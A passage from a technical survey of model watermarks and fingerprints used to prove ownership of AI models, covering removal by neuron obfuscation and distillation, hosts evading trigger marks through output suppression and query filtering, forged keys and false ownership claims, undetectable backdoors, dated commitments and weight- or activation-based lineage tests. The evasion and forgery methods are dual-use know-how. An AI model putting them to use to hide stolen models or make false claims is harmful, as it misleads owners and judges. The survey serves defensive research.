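Yan and colleagues found that an owner could remove the dummy neurons but needed the original marked model to read the mark again. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, report recovering the mark fully. Their program, CANON, runs inputs through the altered network and looks for neurons whose outputs are copies or multiples of one another. It merges or deletes the redundant ones and adjusts every later layer that used them. Jiang and colleagues tested it on four kinds of image network, all trained on handwritten digits, with the same nine schemes and several combinations of the attack. The attack reduced the share of correctly read bits to about half,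 as in an unmarked network, and CANON restored it to its original value every time.

This success rate depends on a comparison with the marked model from before the attack. Jiang and colleagues also report scores for a fallback that doesn't use this comparison. With this fallback, eight of the nine schemes scored between 0.33 and 0.61, which is close to chance, and the ninth scored 0.90 or more. CANON had removed the dummy neurons but apparently hadn't restored the order that the key requires.

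This is less of a problem for a leak, because the owner normally still has the original. But if the suspect model's weights match the original neuron by neuron, that is already strong evidence of copying, and the owner needs the mark only to find out whose copy it was. CANON also can't carry its changes through attention layers, which are central to today's language models, so its results don't directly apply to those models.

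Guo and colleagues avoid the problem by tying the mark to quantities that rewriting cannot change. An attention layer compares tokens using two tables of weights, *W*_Q and *W*_K, but its scores depend only on their product *W*_Q*W*_Kᵀ. If someone multiplies the first table by an invertible matrix *M* and compensates in the second, *M* cancels out:

(*W*_Q*M*)(*M*⁻¹*W*_Kᵀ) = *W*_Q*W*_Kᵀ

The owner computes a matrix *A* from products of this kind, then selects 50 tokens and slightly changes the list of numbers that represents each one. The changes are chosen so that when each list is rearranged in a secret order, multiplying *A* by it gives nearly zero. To read the mark, the owner recomputes *A* from the suspect model and checks whether the secret order gives a result closer to zero than random orders do. The mark hardly affected Llama 3 8B, which averaged 65.6 on ten tests with and without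 it.

The argument that this method survives rewriting is mainly algebraic, while the figures above cover fine-tuning, pruning and quantization. The method also requires the original model, which the owner uses to undo any reordering of the lists. Xu and colleagues describe schemes that instead encode the message in the order or scaling of the weights. This doesn't change the model's answers, but a thief who rearranges the weights again can scramble the message.

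### A host who controls the answers

Someone who sells access to a stolen model can evade its mark without changing the weights. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery and other researchers tested ten schemes for marking language models against a host that knows how the scheme works but not the secret triggers. The host evaded all the triggers in eight schemes, 94 per cent in EditMF, which plants invented facts, and 65 per cent in Gloaguen and colleagues' watermark, which in this test skewed the wording of answers about health.

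The training that makes a trigger mark reliable also helps the host suppress it. A planted answer is usually far more probable than any alternative, so software that steers the model away from its most probable words will suppress the answer even if the host doesn't know the trigger. Doing this to every reply would make the service worse, so the host can limit it to replies where the model is unusually confident. The owner could plant the answers less firmly, but fine-tuning would then erase them sooner.

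Three of the schemes use a computer search to produce their triggers, which look like random characters. To block these triggers, the host uses a small language model to measure how improbable each incoming question is, and refuses the most improbable ones. This blocked almost every trigger with little or no effect on ordinary questions.

The owner can respond by accepting a planted answer anywhere in the reply, not just at the start, or by asking the same question in several ways. The table shows how much this helps for schemes from earlier sections. Losses are relative to the model's normal scores on four standard tests.

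| Planted behaviour | Triggers evaded, main result | Triggers evaded, lenient matching | Loss of performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled text | 100% | 100% | under 5% |
| Perinucleus answers | 100% | 100% | under 5% |
| Phrase pairs (FPEdit) | 100% | about 90% | about 10% |
| Invented facts (EditMF) | 94% | 70–95%, depending on the model | almost none |
| Skewed wording on one subject | 65% | does not apply | 8% |

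These percentages are shares of triggers, and an owner does not need every trigger to work. After the attack on Gloaguen and colleagues' watermark, 35 per cent of single answers still showed a signal that should occur by chance in fewer than 1 per cent. If 35 answers out of 100 show it, and the answers are independent, the odds against coincidence are more than 10^40 to one. The attack weakens the evidence in each answer, but a test of moderate length would still catch the host unless it recognised the subject and refused the questions. One correct answer about an invented novel would also be hard to explain away. For the schemes with 100 per cent evasion, the owner has no working triggers left to use as evidence.

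The attack assumes that the owner can reach the model only through the host's service and that the host has no other model of equal quality. A host with such a model could have it rewrite every answer, or sell it instead. The researchers tested chat models of roughly 1 and 8 billion weights that did not use tools or long reasoning.

Once the owner obtains the weights, the attack no longer works. The suppression is in the software that serves the model, so the owner can run the file with ordinary software and the triggers will work again. The owner can also look for a mark in the weights. The attack is therefore a problem for an owner who suspects a commercial service, but mostly irrelevant when the file is on a public website.

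### How far iSeal answers the problem

Xiong and colleagues designed iSeal for cases where the host of a stolen model controls both its weights and its answers. A secret encoder, kept outside the model, turns a short news text into a string of hexadecimal digits. The owner fine-tunes the model to turn such strings back into the original text plus extra symbols from an error-correcting code. A trusted judge tests a suspect service by sending it an encoded text and checking whether the reply is similar enough to the original. The judge can use a new text for each test.

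The mark worked every time on 12 language models with up to 13 billion weights. It also withstood fine-tuning, 8-bit storage, attempts to unlearn a known trigger, and changes to the replies such as deleting words, swapping synonyms and paraphrasing. The mark lowered scores on a set of language-understanding tests. Three models lost one to three percentage points, but Mistral 7B fell from 64 to 55 per cent.

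The mathematical guarantee covers only limited tampering. If the code lengthens a message from *n* symbols to *N*, it can correct up to (*N* − *n*)/2 wrong symbols. For example, if it lengthens 40 symbols to 80, the owner can recover the message as long as the host changes no more than 20. Refusing to answer counts as changing all 80, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

iSeal is a good defence against hosts who edit replies or unlearn individual triggers, but not yet against hosts who screen questions, because a string of hexadecimal digits looks nothing like an ordinary question. Programmers do sometimes paste such strings into a chat, but a host could refuse to answer them and lose few customers. Xiong and colleagues did not test iSeal against a filter on incoming questions or against suppression of the model's favourite words. Their default encoder is also linear, so in principle someone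 with enough pairs of texts and codes could work it out completely, and it would become less secret with use.

### Training a new model on the old one's answers

Distillation removes a weight mark completely. The new model starts from its own random weights, often in a network of a different shape, and learns only from the old model's outputs. Its weights have no connection with the owner's secret signs, so the correlation is the same as for any unmarked model and the test will miss the copy.

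Most trigger marks disappear too, because the thief's questions don't include the triggers. *DeepTracer* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds that abstract pictures used as triggers activate different parts of an image classifier than ordinary pictures do. A new model can therefore learn the ordinary task without learning anything about the triggers.

One remedy is to train the classifier to represent triggers and ordinary examples in similar ways, as Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2021) did in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*. DeepTracer also builds the triggers themselves from ordinary pictures. Each trigger combines four shrunken pictures from different classes, and the owner labels it with the class to which an unmarked classifier gives the lowest probability. During training, an extra loss term makes the network represent triggers more like ordinary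 pictures with the same label. The owner then trains a trial copy and keeps only the triggers that work on both the marked model and the copy but not on an unmarked model.

Yang and colleagues simulated several kinds of theft on their own classifiers. In the results below, the thief sent public pictures to the classifier and received only the predicted labels. The last three columns give the percentage of triggers that still worked on the copy.

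| Data set | Accuracy of DeepTracer's original | Accuracy of its copy | DeepTracer | Entangled triggers | Abstract pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | 91% | 65% | 100% | 0% | 18% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86% | 67% | 75% | 5% | 25% |
| CIFAR-100 | 51% | 34% | 100% | 1% | 1% |

Entangled triggers did better against another kind of theft, in which the thief starts from a few of the owner's training pictures. On CIFAR-10, 71 to 80 per cent of the triggers worked on the copy. But they lowered the original model's accuracy by four percentage points, and in this comparison only 19 per cent of them worked on the original.

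Across all three data sets and the three main kinds of theft, between 31.5 and 100 per cent of DeepTracer's triggers worked on the copies, above the 20 per cent threshold. The lowest figure came from a CIFAR-100 copy that was only 14 per cent accurate and would be of little use to a thief.

The threshold is less well supported than those in earlier sections. All of DeepTracer's triggers for a given model share one label, so the binomial formula does not apply. Yang and colleagues instead set the threshold at 20 per cent by comparing marked and unmarked models. They found no false positives, but an independently trained classifier might still confuse the composite pictures in the same way.

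The main tests also used image classifiers. For language models, a skew in ordinary wording seems the more natural approach, because a thief who collects French answers from Gloaguen and colleagues' model would collect the skew with them.

### What theory promises

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to add a hidden trigger, or backdoor, to any classifier so that nobody who can only query it could feasibly find an input on which it differs from the original. The backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid digital signature, so finding one would mean forging a signature. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as much of internet security already does.

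A thief with the weights could still notice the part of the network that checks signatures. For one simple type of model, which learns from randomly chosen wave patterns called random Fourier features, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that even someone with the weights and the training data cannot detect the backdoor. The proof assumes that a problem related to lattice-based cryptography is hard to solve. No such proof covers today's large language models, and a thief can defeat a trigger without finding it, because distillation can leave the trigger behind and a host can withhold or alter suspicious answers.

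In *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024) mark a language model by adding small random numbers to the biases in its last layer. These biases are constants that make each token a little more or less likely, whatever the text. The owner can detect the mark in the model's writing. They proved that a thief cannot remove the mark without making the text worse, assuming the thief knows too little about what a high-quality model looks like. In their experiments on models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion weights, random changes to the model lowered the detection rate to 50 per cent only when the text's quality score had fallen to 0 out of 100.

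The assumption about the thief's knowledge is essential. A thief who knew the original biases could restore them. One with enough data and computing power could train a fresh model that never had the mark, and no watermark can prevent that. But as Yan and colleagues point out, removing a mark is worthwhile only if it takes fewer resources than training a model from scratch.

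## False claims, and proving that the mark came first

A thief who cannot remove the owner's mark may be able to produce a rival one without changing the model. Reading a mark requires a key, and anyone who has the weights can search for a key that appears to reveal a mark in them. An owner therefore has to prove that its key is older than the disputed copy, and that it did not choose the key to fit the weights.

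### A key made to fit

In Uchida and colleagues' method, the owner reads each bit of the message by multiplying the model's weights by one row of the key and adding the products. A positive sum means 1 and a negative sum means 0. A forger can make a key that reads out their own message without changing the model. They fill a table with random numbers, compute the sums and multiply every row that gives the wrong sign by −1. The resulting key still looks random. Its sums will be smaller than those of a genuine mark, but the forger can enlarge them by adding a small multiple of the weights to each row that should give a 1 and subtracting it from the other rows.

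A faint pattern is as easy to forge. An honest owner tosses a coin for each of 10,000 weights and moves the weight by 0.06*σ* in that direction, after which about 52.4 per cent of the weights have the same sign as their coin. A forger leaves the weights alone and biases the coins, choosing +1 for weight *wᵢ* with probability

1/(1 + e^(−2*γwᵢ*/*σ*²))

This gives the same 52.4 per cent and the same correlation of six standard errors. If the weights are normally distributed, comparing the key with the weights cannot show which came first.

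*Hashed Watermark as a Filter* reports an experiment that forged a key by training it while keeping the weights of a marked image classifier fixed. With Uchida and colleagues' method, the forged key recovered 100 per cent of the forger's message.

The forgery works on unmarked models too. *MeMark* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) marks spiking neural networks, whose neurons exchange pulses. Each bit of the mark depends on whether a chosen neuron's internal voltage is above its firing threshold at a chosen moment while the network processes a secret input. On an unmarked network with about a million weights, a random key matched 13 of 32 bits. A claimant who could adjust only the secret input matched 18, but one who chose the neurons and the expected bits after inspecting the network matched all 32.

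In a marked language model of the same type, with 215 million weights, all 20 genuine keys passed the test and none of 30,000 random keys did. A low false-positive rate for random keys does not protect against a key that somebody chose after seeing the model.

### Two "originals"

A judge could ask both sides for the model as it was before marking. Guo and colleagues argue that a dispute depends on who can produce an unmarked original and a copy with only one mark. A thief who only adds a second mark fails this test, because all the thief's versions still contain the owner's mark.

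It does not defeat a thief with a fitted key. The thief subtracts the forged pattern from the stolen model and presents the result as the original. For the faint pattern above, the correlations are then roughly as follows, in standard errors:

| Model | Owner's key | Forger's key |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's original | 0 | 6 |
| Disputed model | 6 | 6 |
| Forger's "original" | 6 | 0 |

Guo and colleagues consider this tactic and reply that the owner's mark is still readable in the forged original. But the forger can also use their key to find a mark in the genuine original. Both sides can therefore show the same result, so the judge needs evidence from outside the models.

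### Dated commitments

A commitment can supply that evidence. The owner publishes a hash of the key and the model. Nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the data, or find different data that give the same hash. In MeMark, the owner computes

*c* = *H*(key, owner, release, *H*(marked model))

and has an outside service date *c* before the model's release. In a dispute, the owner reveals the key and anyone can recompute *c*. A forger who fitted a key to the released model has only a later date.

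Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), who are not the group that developed PPMoE, set out a general form for such disputes in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*. An accuser gives a judge a trigger set and a dated commitment. The judge checks that the accuser's model and the suspect model both give the chosen answers, that the commitment covers this accuser, model and trigger set, and that it is older than any commitment by the suspect. Most of the schemes they surveyed did not explicitly require a date, and they knew of no existing model that had one.

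Riaño and colleagues acknowledge that an accuser could still register many keys and reveal only the one that happens to fit, which raises the false-positive rate.

Owners can also date the training itself. *PoLO* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides training into stages and derives each stage's mark from a hash of the previous stage. Someone who has only the finished model must forge the whole chain of stages, which took 1.1 to 4 times the resources of an honest proof. But the paper does not cover theft by insiders, who might take the earlier stages too.

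### False evidence registered in advance

A date does not stop an accuser who prepares false evidence before the suspect model exists. Liu and colleagues demonstrated this with adversarial examples, which are pictures altered so slightly that people still see the original content but a classifier mislabels them. Separately trained classifiers often make the same mistakes on such pictures. The accuser alters 100 pictures until their own model and several others all give the same wrong labels, then registers the pictures and labels as a trigger set. A classifier that a competitor later trains for the same task is likely to give those labels too.

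The judge's threshold affects the results. Liu and colleagues set their middle threshold at the average number of matches across independent models and real copies, and their strict threshold at the lowest number among real copies. In the table, the accuser and the innocent suspect used different network designs and different training data. "Amazon" is the company's Rekognition service, which the researchers could only query. All figures are percentages of triggers.

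| Type of evidence | CIFAR-10: matches | Middle / strict threshold | Amazon: matches | Middle / strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels (Adi and colleagues) | 94 | 29 / 48 | 68 | 42 / 59 |
| Entangled triggers | 69 | 33 / 64 | 68 | 3 / 2 |
| Triggers disguised as ordinary pictures | 94 | 62 / 100 | 68 | 56 / 56 |
| Wrong answers planted in a service's replies (DAWN) | 69 | 39 / 76 | 68 | 26 / 45 |
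| Natural fingerprint based on adversarial examples | 94 | 58 / 87 | 68 | 29 / 36 |

The false claims passed the middle threshold every time. The strict threshold stopped them only for disguised triggers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and for DAWN in one of three CIFAR-10 tests. With a strict threshold, more real copies also go undetected. The Amazon test allowed only two answers, so its result is less striking than it looks, but it shows that the method can work against a commercial model whose design and training data the accuser doesn't know.

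The attack takes little computing time. Making the false triggers took less than 20 minutes on one processor, and training the ten helper models for CIFAR-10 took about three hours. The accuser's model can be less accurate than the suspect's. On CIFAR-10, an accuser's model with 75 per cent accuracy passed the middle thresholds against a suspect model with 86 per cent.

If the labels were random, 94 matches out of 100 would be practically impossible by luck, according to the binomial formula. The formula does not apply here because the accuser chose the pictures to suit the labels. An honest owner's calculation is therefore convincing only if the judge can verify that the labels were random.

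Natural fingerprints have a similar weakness. Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FIT-Print*, altered pictures to make them unusually easy, so that all good classifiers would respond alike. With one method, this reduced the average distance between unrelated models from 0.131 to 0.093, below the 0.108 average for real copies. They propose comparing the suspect's responses with a signature fixed in advance instead of with another model's. In their tests, this stopped every false claim and still recognised every real copy.

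Both studies concern classifiers, and Liu and colleagues assume that the accuser has data similar to the suspect's. A false claim may be harder to make against a model trained on rare or private data.

### What the remedies cost

Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge train several independent models and reject any evidence that also implicates them. These control models provide little evidence about a very low false-positive rate, but they are good at catching this fraud. If a false trigger set implicates nine in ten innocent models, the chance that five independent controls all fail to expose it is one in 100,000. Training controls would be far too expensive for large language models, so a judge would have to use other developers' models.

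Tests on control models also require a dated commitment. Without one, the accuser can fit the triggers to the suspect model alone, and the tests won't reveal it. An accuser who can query the control models can also design triggers that don't work on them. Liu and colleagues therefore advise judges to limit the number of disputes or charge for them.

The judge could instead supply the triggers. This works for triggers with random labels, but owners would have to involve the judge in every model they mark, even though few models end up in a dispute. It does not work for DAWN, whose triggers come from customers' queries.

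An innocent developer can also guard against false claims by training a classifier to resist adversarial examples. In one test, this cut false matches from 94.3 to 32.5 per cent, still above the middle threshold for random labels. It also lowered accuracy from 86.3 to 83.1 per cent, and it can make training 3 to 30 times longer.

### Keys that the owner cannot choose freely

A fixed public procedure can pick the answers instead of the owner. In *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024) start with ten questions and a list of 256 short answers, such as "Sure". They hash each question together with all the questions and the whole list, then use the last byte of the result to pick that question's answer. Changing one question therefore means picking all ten answers again. The owner then trains the model to give the chosen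 answers.

The chance of guessing all ten answers is at most 1 in 256^10, or about 1 in 10^24. But the test requires only two correct answers out of ten. Russinovich and colleagues put its false-positive rate at 1 in 22,000, assuming an unmarked model gives any particular answer one time in a thousand.

That is too high if a forger can try many sets of questions. Suppose the forger finds 20 questions that the model already answers with something on the list. Each hash has a 1 in 256 chance of picking the model's own answer, so a set of ten questions has at least two matches about once in 1,500 tries. Twenty questions give 184,756 sets of ten, so many sets will pass, and a computer can find them almost instantly. If almost every chatbot answers these questions alike, the forger can even register a set before the suspect model exists. Requiring eight matches would lower the chance to about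 1 in 4 × 10^17 per set, and a copy that gives each planted answer 90 per cent of the time would still pass 93 per cent of the time.

NeuralMark, the method in *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, applies the same idea to weights. The owner fills the key *K* with random numbers and uses the hash of that key as the message, *b* = *H*(*K*). The message also determines which weights carry the mark. The owner writes it repeatedly along a list of weights, keeps the weights that line up with a 1, and repeats this on the remaining weights until four rounds have left about a sixteenth of them. After averaging groups of these weights, the owner embeds *b* by adding a term to the training loss, as Uchida and colleagues did.

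A claim passes the test only if at least 226 of 256 bits match and *b* is the hash of *K*. A forger who adjusts *K* to fit the weights unpredictably changes *b*, and with it the choice of weights. Each attempt has about a 1 in 10^38 chance of success. Forged keys matched about 49 per cent of the bits in the experiments, but this average comes from only ten random forgeries per data set, so the calculation is the main evidence that forgery would fail.

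NeuralMark's watermark also survived attempts to write a second mark over it. When the attacker's mark had a thousand times the weight in the training loss, the owner could still read every bit, compared with 54 per cent of bits under Uchida and colleagues' method. The networks tested were small by today's standards, and the largest were versions of GPT-2.

A faint pattern could also use a hash, by generating all its coin tosses from a short secret seed. The threshold would then have to be higher, because a forger can search for a seed that happens to match. A threshold of six standard errors, which a random pattern passes about one time in a billion, is enough against coincidence but not against a forger who tries a billion seeds. A threshold of twelve reduces the chance to about 1 in 10^32 per seed. With 160,000 weights at the same amplitude, a genuine mark scores 24 standard errors and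 passes easily.

A hash limits the choice of key but doesn't identify who chose it. In *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), the trigger pattern comes from a hash of the owner's digital signature, which an authority can verify. The owner embeds the pattern while training the model from scratch. The design is meant to prevent a thief from adding a second pattern to the finished model.

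### A protocol from training to verdict

The following protocol combines these defences for a model with recipient marks.

1. The owner draws a long random seed for each copy, derives the key and the recipient's codeword from it by a published procedure, and marks the copy. Only the owner knows the seed.
2. The owner hashes the seed together with its own name, the recipient's name and the hash of the marked file. A timestamping service dates the result before delivery. The service learns none of the inputs.
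3. The recipient receives the file but not the seed, and signs a receipt that states the file's hash.
4. When a suspect model appears, the owner downloads it and tests it in private. If the owner can only query the model, the host sees every trigger.
5. The owner gives the seed and the marked file to a neutral examiner, who promises to keep them secret. The suspect provides its model and any dated commitment of its own. Both sides accept the threshold and the control models before the test.
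6. The examiner recomputes the commitment, checks its date, derives the key and tests the marked file, the suspect model and the controls.
7. The examiner reports the matches and the false-positive rate. If both sides have valid marks in the suspect model, the examiner checks whether either mark is also in the other side's registered file, and which commitment is older.

The accused may want their own expert to inspect the key, and after that the owner should assume it is no longer secret. An owner with thousands of recipients can combine the commitments in a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes. The owner then needs to publish only one value and can reveal one entry at a time. *Towards Practical Watermark for Deep Neural Networks in Federated Learning* (2021) uses such a tree.

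The protocol depends on institutions as well as mathematics. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* calls for a third party to ensure that registered triggers are unique and not generic, but Shao and colleagues note that the law has no mature provisions for such a verifier.

### Proving a match without revealing the key

Opening the commitment exposes the triggers, as testing a hostile service does, so the owner can't rely on them again. *Knowledge-Free Black-Box Watermark and Ownership Proof for Image Classification Neural Networks* (2022) lists this as a security risk of schemes that submit the trigger set as evidence. An owner who planted several sets should therefore commit to each one separately. Opening the commitment to a weight mark is equally risky, because anyone who learns the key can subtract the pattern from the weights.

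A zero-knowledge proof avoids the disclosure because it shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. *ZKROWNN* (2023) applies this to a mark that appears inside the network when it processes a secret input. A one-time setup turns the test for the mark into a fixed series of arithmetic operations and produces one key for making proofs and another for checking them. The owner runs the test with the secret input and obtains a short proof that the suspect model contains the mark. Anyone with the checking key can verify the proof without learning the input or the mark.

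ZKROWNN assumes that the owner follows the protocol. Its proof shows that someone knows a key that finds a mark in the model, so a forger who has fitted a key to the model could produce the same proof. The forgery is harder to expose because the key stays secret and nobody can inspect it. A sound proof of ownership would also have to show that the same key opens a dated commitment, comes from the prescribed hash and finds no mark in the control models.

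Zero-knowledge proofs also do not hide triggers from a hostile host, which has to receive the triggers to answer them. The proofs are most useful when the owner has the suspect model's weights and wants to keep the key from the accused and the public. Proving that a mark is present should also take much less computation than proving how somebody trained a model. According to Deng and colleagues, a zero-knowledge proof of one training step took about 15 minutes for a network with 10 million weights.

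### When the owner could be the leaker

None of these defences protects a recipient from a dishonest owner. The owner has recipient 7's marked copy or can make it again, so the owner could publish it and accuse recipient 7, and every date and hash would still be correct. An employee of the owner, or a hacker who broke into the owner's archive, could cause the same false accusation without the owner's knowledge. If the owner also holds the marked copy, the mark cannot show whether the leak came from the owner or the recipient.

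The same problem arises in federated learning, where the aggregator marks and holds every participant's copy, as in Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González's method.

*Regulating Ownership Verification for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) warns that a seller could leave a hidden mark in a model and later use it to reclaim ownership from the buyer. It calls for a test that lets buyers confirm, without any key, that a model contains no marks. Such a test would conflict with the secrecy that a good mark needs.

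Pfitzmann and Schunter proposed asymmetric fingerprinting in 1996 to protect buyers from false accusations. The buyer ends up with a marked copy that the seller has never seen and could not have made. If the copy leaks, the seller can identify the buyer and prove it to a judge.

One way to do this uses encryption that allows addition without decryption. In Paillier's system, multiplying two encrypted numbers gives an encryption of their sum: *E*(*a*) × *E*(*b*) = *E*(*a* + *b*). Suppose the buyer's secret bit *x* is +1 or −1. The buyer sends *E*(*x*), and the seller, who knows the weight *wᵢ* and the sign *sᵢ*, computes

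*E*(*wᵢ*) × *E*(*x*)^(*γsᵢ*) = *E*(*wᵢ* + *γsᵢx*)

with all values scaled to whole numbers. The buyer decrypts the marked weight. The seller never sees *x*, and the buyer never sees the unmarked weight.

The seller must also make sure the buyer sent a proper codeword. In *An Asymmetric Fingerprinting Scheme based on Tardos Codes*, the seller asks the buyer to reveal a random sample of positions. This tells the buyer some of the positions the seller will use for tracing, and a colluder could tamper with those.

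Nobody appears to have built such a scheme for AI models. In DeepMarks, BlackCATT and PPMoE, whoever adds the marks also has the marked copies. *Model Copyright Protection in Buyer-seller Environment* (2023) deals with sales of models, but the advantages it claims are that its method takes little computation and doesn't require encrypting the model.

Faint patterns look suitable because they only require addition. A 355-bit codeword, the length calculated earlier for two colluders, would require encrypting 14.2 million weights at 40,000 weights per bit. At 512 bytes per encrypted weight, a usual size for Paillier encryption, that is about 7 gigabytes per recipient, which is manageable for a company delivering a large model. It would be harder to check the codewords and trace colluders without revealing too much to the seller.

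In a simpler arrangement, an independent service marks the copies, delivers them and keeps the keys, so the owner never has a recipient's copy. The owner and the recipients then have to trust the service not to leak a copy.

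## Showing descent without a planted mark

An owner who can download the suspect model can often show that it is a copy by comparing it with the original. A retrained copy usually resembles its source much more than an independently trained model does. This resemblance is a natural fingerprint, which does not reduce the model's performance and also works for models released without a mark. The owner still needs a planted mark to find out which recipient leaked a copy, and often needs one when the suspect model is available only as a service.

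### Why a copy stays close to its source

Training normally starts from random weights. A network can do the same job with many different sets of weights, so two developers who start from different random values end up with weights that hardly resemble each other, even if they use the same design. Fine-tuning starts from weights that already work well and adjusts them only slightly.

To measure the difference, the owner writes out each model's weights as one long list and computes the cosine similarity of the two lists, *a* and *b*:

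cosine similarity = Σ *aᵢbᵢ* / √(Σ *aᵢ*² × Σ *bᵢ*²)

The similarity is 1 if the lists are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. If fine-tuning adds independent changes with standard deviation *δ* to weights with standard deviation *σ*, the similarity is *σ*/√(*σ*² + *δ*²). Such changes weaken a faint pattern by the same factor.

*Human-Readable Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compared 14 models with Meta's LLaMA 7B. The ten descendants of LLaMA 7B scored between 0.9958 and 0.9998. By the formula above, their weights had changed by only 2 to 9 per cent of their typical size. The four independent models scored between 0.0095 and 0.0151. Meta's LLaMA 2, a new model of similar design, scored the highest of these four.

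Independent models' scores are tiny, but they are not pure chance. Two random lists of seven billion numbers would typically score about 0.00001. The real models probably score a thousand times higher because some weights, such as those that scale the signals between layers, tend to be positive in every model. The owner therefore can't calculate a false-positive rate from a bell curve, as they could with a secret pattern of coin tosses, and has to measure how independent models score instead. That is good enough here because the gap between related and independent models is so wide.

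Zeng and colleagues also tried to make a copy of LLaMA less similar to its source by fine-tuning it with a loss term that penalised similarity to the original weights. When the similarity had fallen to 0.97, the average score on eight tests had dropped from 62.5 to 40.3 per cent. At 0.87 it was 33.4 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. This was a crude method, and the result doesn't rule out others that would leave the model usable.

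### Comparing weights after a thief has rearranged them

A thief can reduce the cosine similarity to almost nothing by reordering the neurons, without affecting the model's answers. The method of Zeng and colleagues, now called HuRef, therefore compares products of weights that such changes leave alone. One of them is

*M* = *X W*_Q *W*_Kᵀ *X*ᵀ

*W*_Q and *W*_K are the attention tables that Guo and colleagues also multiplied together, and *X* contains the lists of numbers that represent 4,096 chosen tokens. An invertible matrix that disguises the attention tables cancels out here too, and so does a matrix *P* that reorders the entries of those lists:

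(*XP*)(*P*⁻¹*W*_Q)(*W*_Kᵀ*P*)(*P*⁻¹*X*ᵀ) = *X W*_Q *W*_Kᵀ *X*ᵀ

HuRef uses three products of this kind from each of the last two layers. The tokens are among the rarest in a standard collection of text, because further training is least likely to change those. These are some of the results for LLaMA 7B:

| Model | Relationship to LLaMA 7B | Similarity of weights | Similarity of products |
|---|---|---|---|
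| Alpaca | fine-tuned | 0.9998 | 0.9995 |
| Vicuna | fine-tuned | 0.9987 | 0.9942 |
| Chinese-Alpaca | further trained in Chinese | 0.9958 | 0.9135 |
| InternLM | independent | 0.0120 | 0.0003 |
| LLaMA 2 | independent | 0.0151 | 0.0316 |

A developer that keeps its weights secret may not want to publish these products either, since they reveal something about the model. Zeng and colleagues propose that the developer instead turn them into a computer-generated picture of a dog and publish that, with a zero-knowledge proof that it followed the procedure. Related models should produce similar dogs. When Zeng and colleagues tested this, 72 people each answered 51 questions about the pictures and were right 95 per cent of the time. But the image generator sometimes draws similar dogs for unrelated models, so the products themselves would be better evidence in a dispute.

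### Comparing what happens inside the models

Comparing weights works less well after very long further training. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares activations, the numbers that a model's neurons produce while it processes a text.

They give both models the same 200 texts and record the activations in one layer. For each model, they then make a table with 200 rows and 200 columns that shows how similar its activations are for every pair of texts. After centring the two tables, *A* and *B*, so that every row and column averages zero, they compute

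CKA = Σ *AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ* / √(Σ *Aᵢⱼ*² × Σ *Bᵢⱼ*²)

CKA (centred kernel alignment) is the cosine similarity of the tables. Because the tables record only how the texts relate to each other, the score does not depend on the order of the neurons, and the two models can have different numbers of neurons.

With Llama 2 7B as the original, descendants averaged 0.96 over all pairs of layers and unrelated models averaged 0.24. In layer 18 alone, descendants averaged 0.997 and unrelated models 0.222. The next table shows how well both methods worked after further training.

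| Descendant of Llama 2 7B | Tokens of further training | HuRef's products | REEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 | 370 million | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| Chinese-Llama-2 | 13 billion | 0.500 | 0.997 |
| Code Llama | 500 billion | 0.255 | 0.995 |
| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.226 | 0.996 |

Llemma's further training was about a third as long as the original training of Llama 2. Zhang and colleagues count HuRef as ineffective in such cases, which is a little harsh because Llemma's score of 0.226 is seven times the highest that Zeng and colleagues found for an independent model, though that test used a different original model.

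Another HuRef result is probably misleading. For WizardMath, a descendant with 1.8 billion tokens of further training, the plain similarity of the weights was only 0.025, while HuRef's products scored 0.999. Training is very unlikely to have changed nearly all the weights while leaving their products intact. More likely, the two lists of weights were misaligned, which happens if one model has an extra token in its vocabulary and every later weight shifts by a few thousand places.

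REEF is better at identifying a suspect model's family than its exact parent. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reports a test on 22 suspect models, with close relatives of the true parent among the candidates. REEF ranked the true parent first for 15 suspects and in the top three for 21. The gap between the scores of related and unrelated models also depends on the texts used for the comparison. Zhang and colleagues found a gap of about 0.8 with one set of questions and 0.5 with a collection of statements about minority groups. An owner should therefore choose the texts and the threshold before testing the suspect.

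### Llama3-V and a skill that nobody planted

HuRef and REEF need the suspect model's weights, but a model's answers can also reveal that it was copied. Llama3-V, a model for text and pictures released in 2024, was derived from the Chinese model MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 without proper attribution. According to *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, public scrutiny of its behaviour eventually led to its withdrawal.

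The most telling evidence was that both models had the unusual ability to read ancient Chinese characters on bamboo slips. MiniCPM's developers had taught their model to do this with pictures they had labelled themselves and not published, so another team could hardly have trained the same skill into its own model.

The pictures worked like a trigger set, although nobody had planned it. They were secret inputs that an unrelated model was unlikely to answer correctly. Training the model to read them was also useful in itself, unlike training it on scrambled text or random labels.

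This evidence is harder to quantify than responses to a planted trigger set, because the correct reading of a character is not a random label. A team with its own photographs of the slips could learn it honestly. Shared mistakes are more persuasive, since teams working independently should seldom make the same ones. A developer may not have such a skill to point to, but one with unusual private data could record a dated commitment to some of it before releasing the model.

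### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

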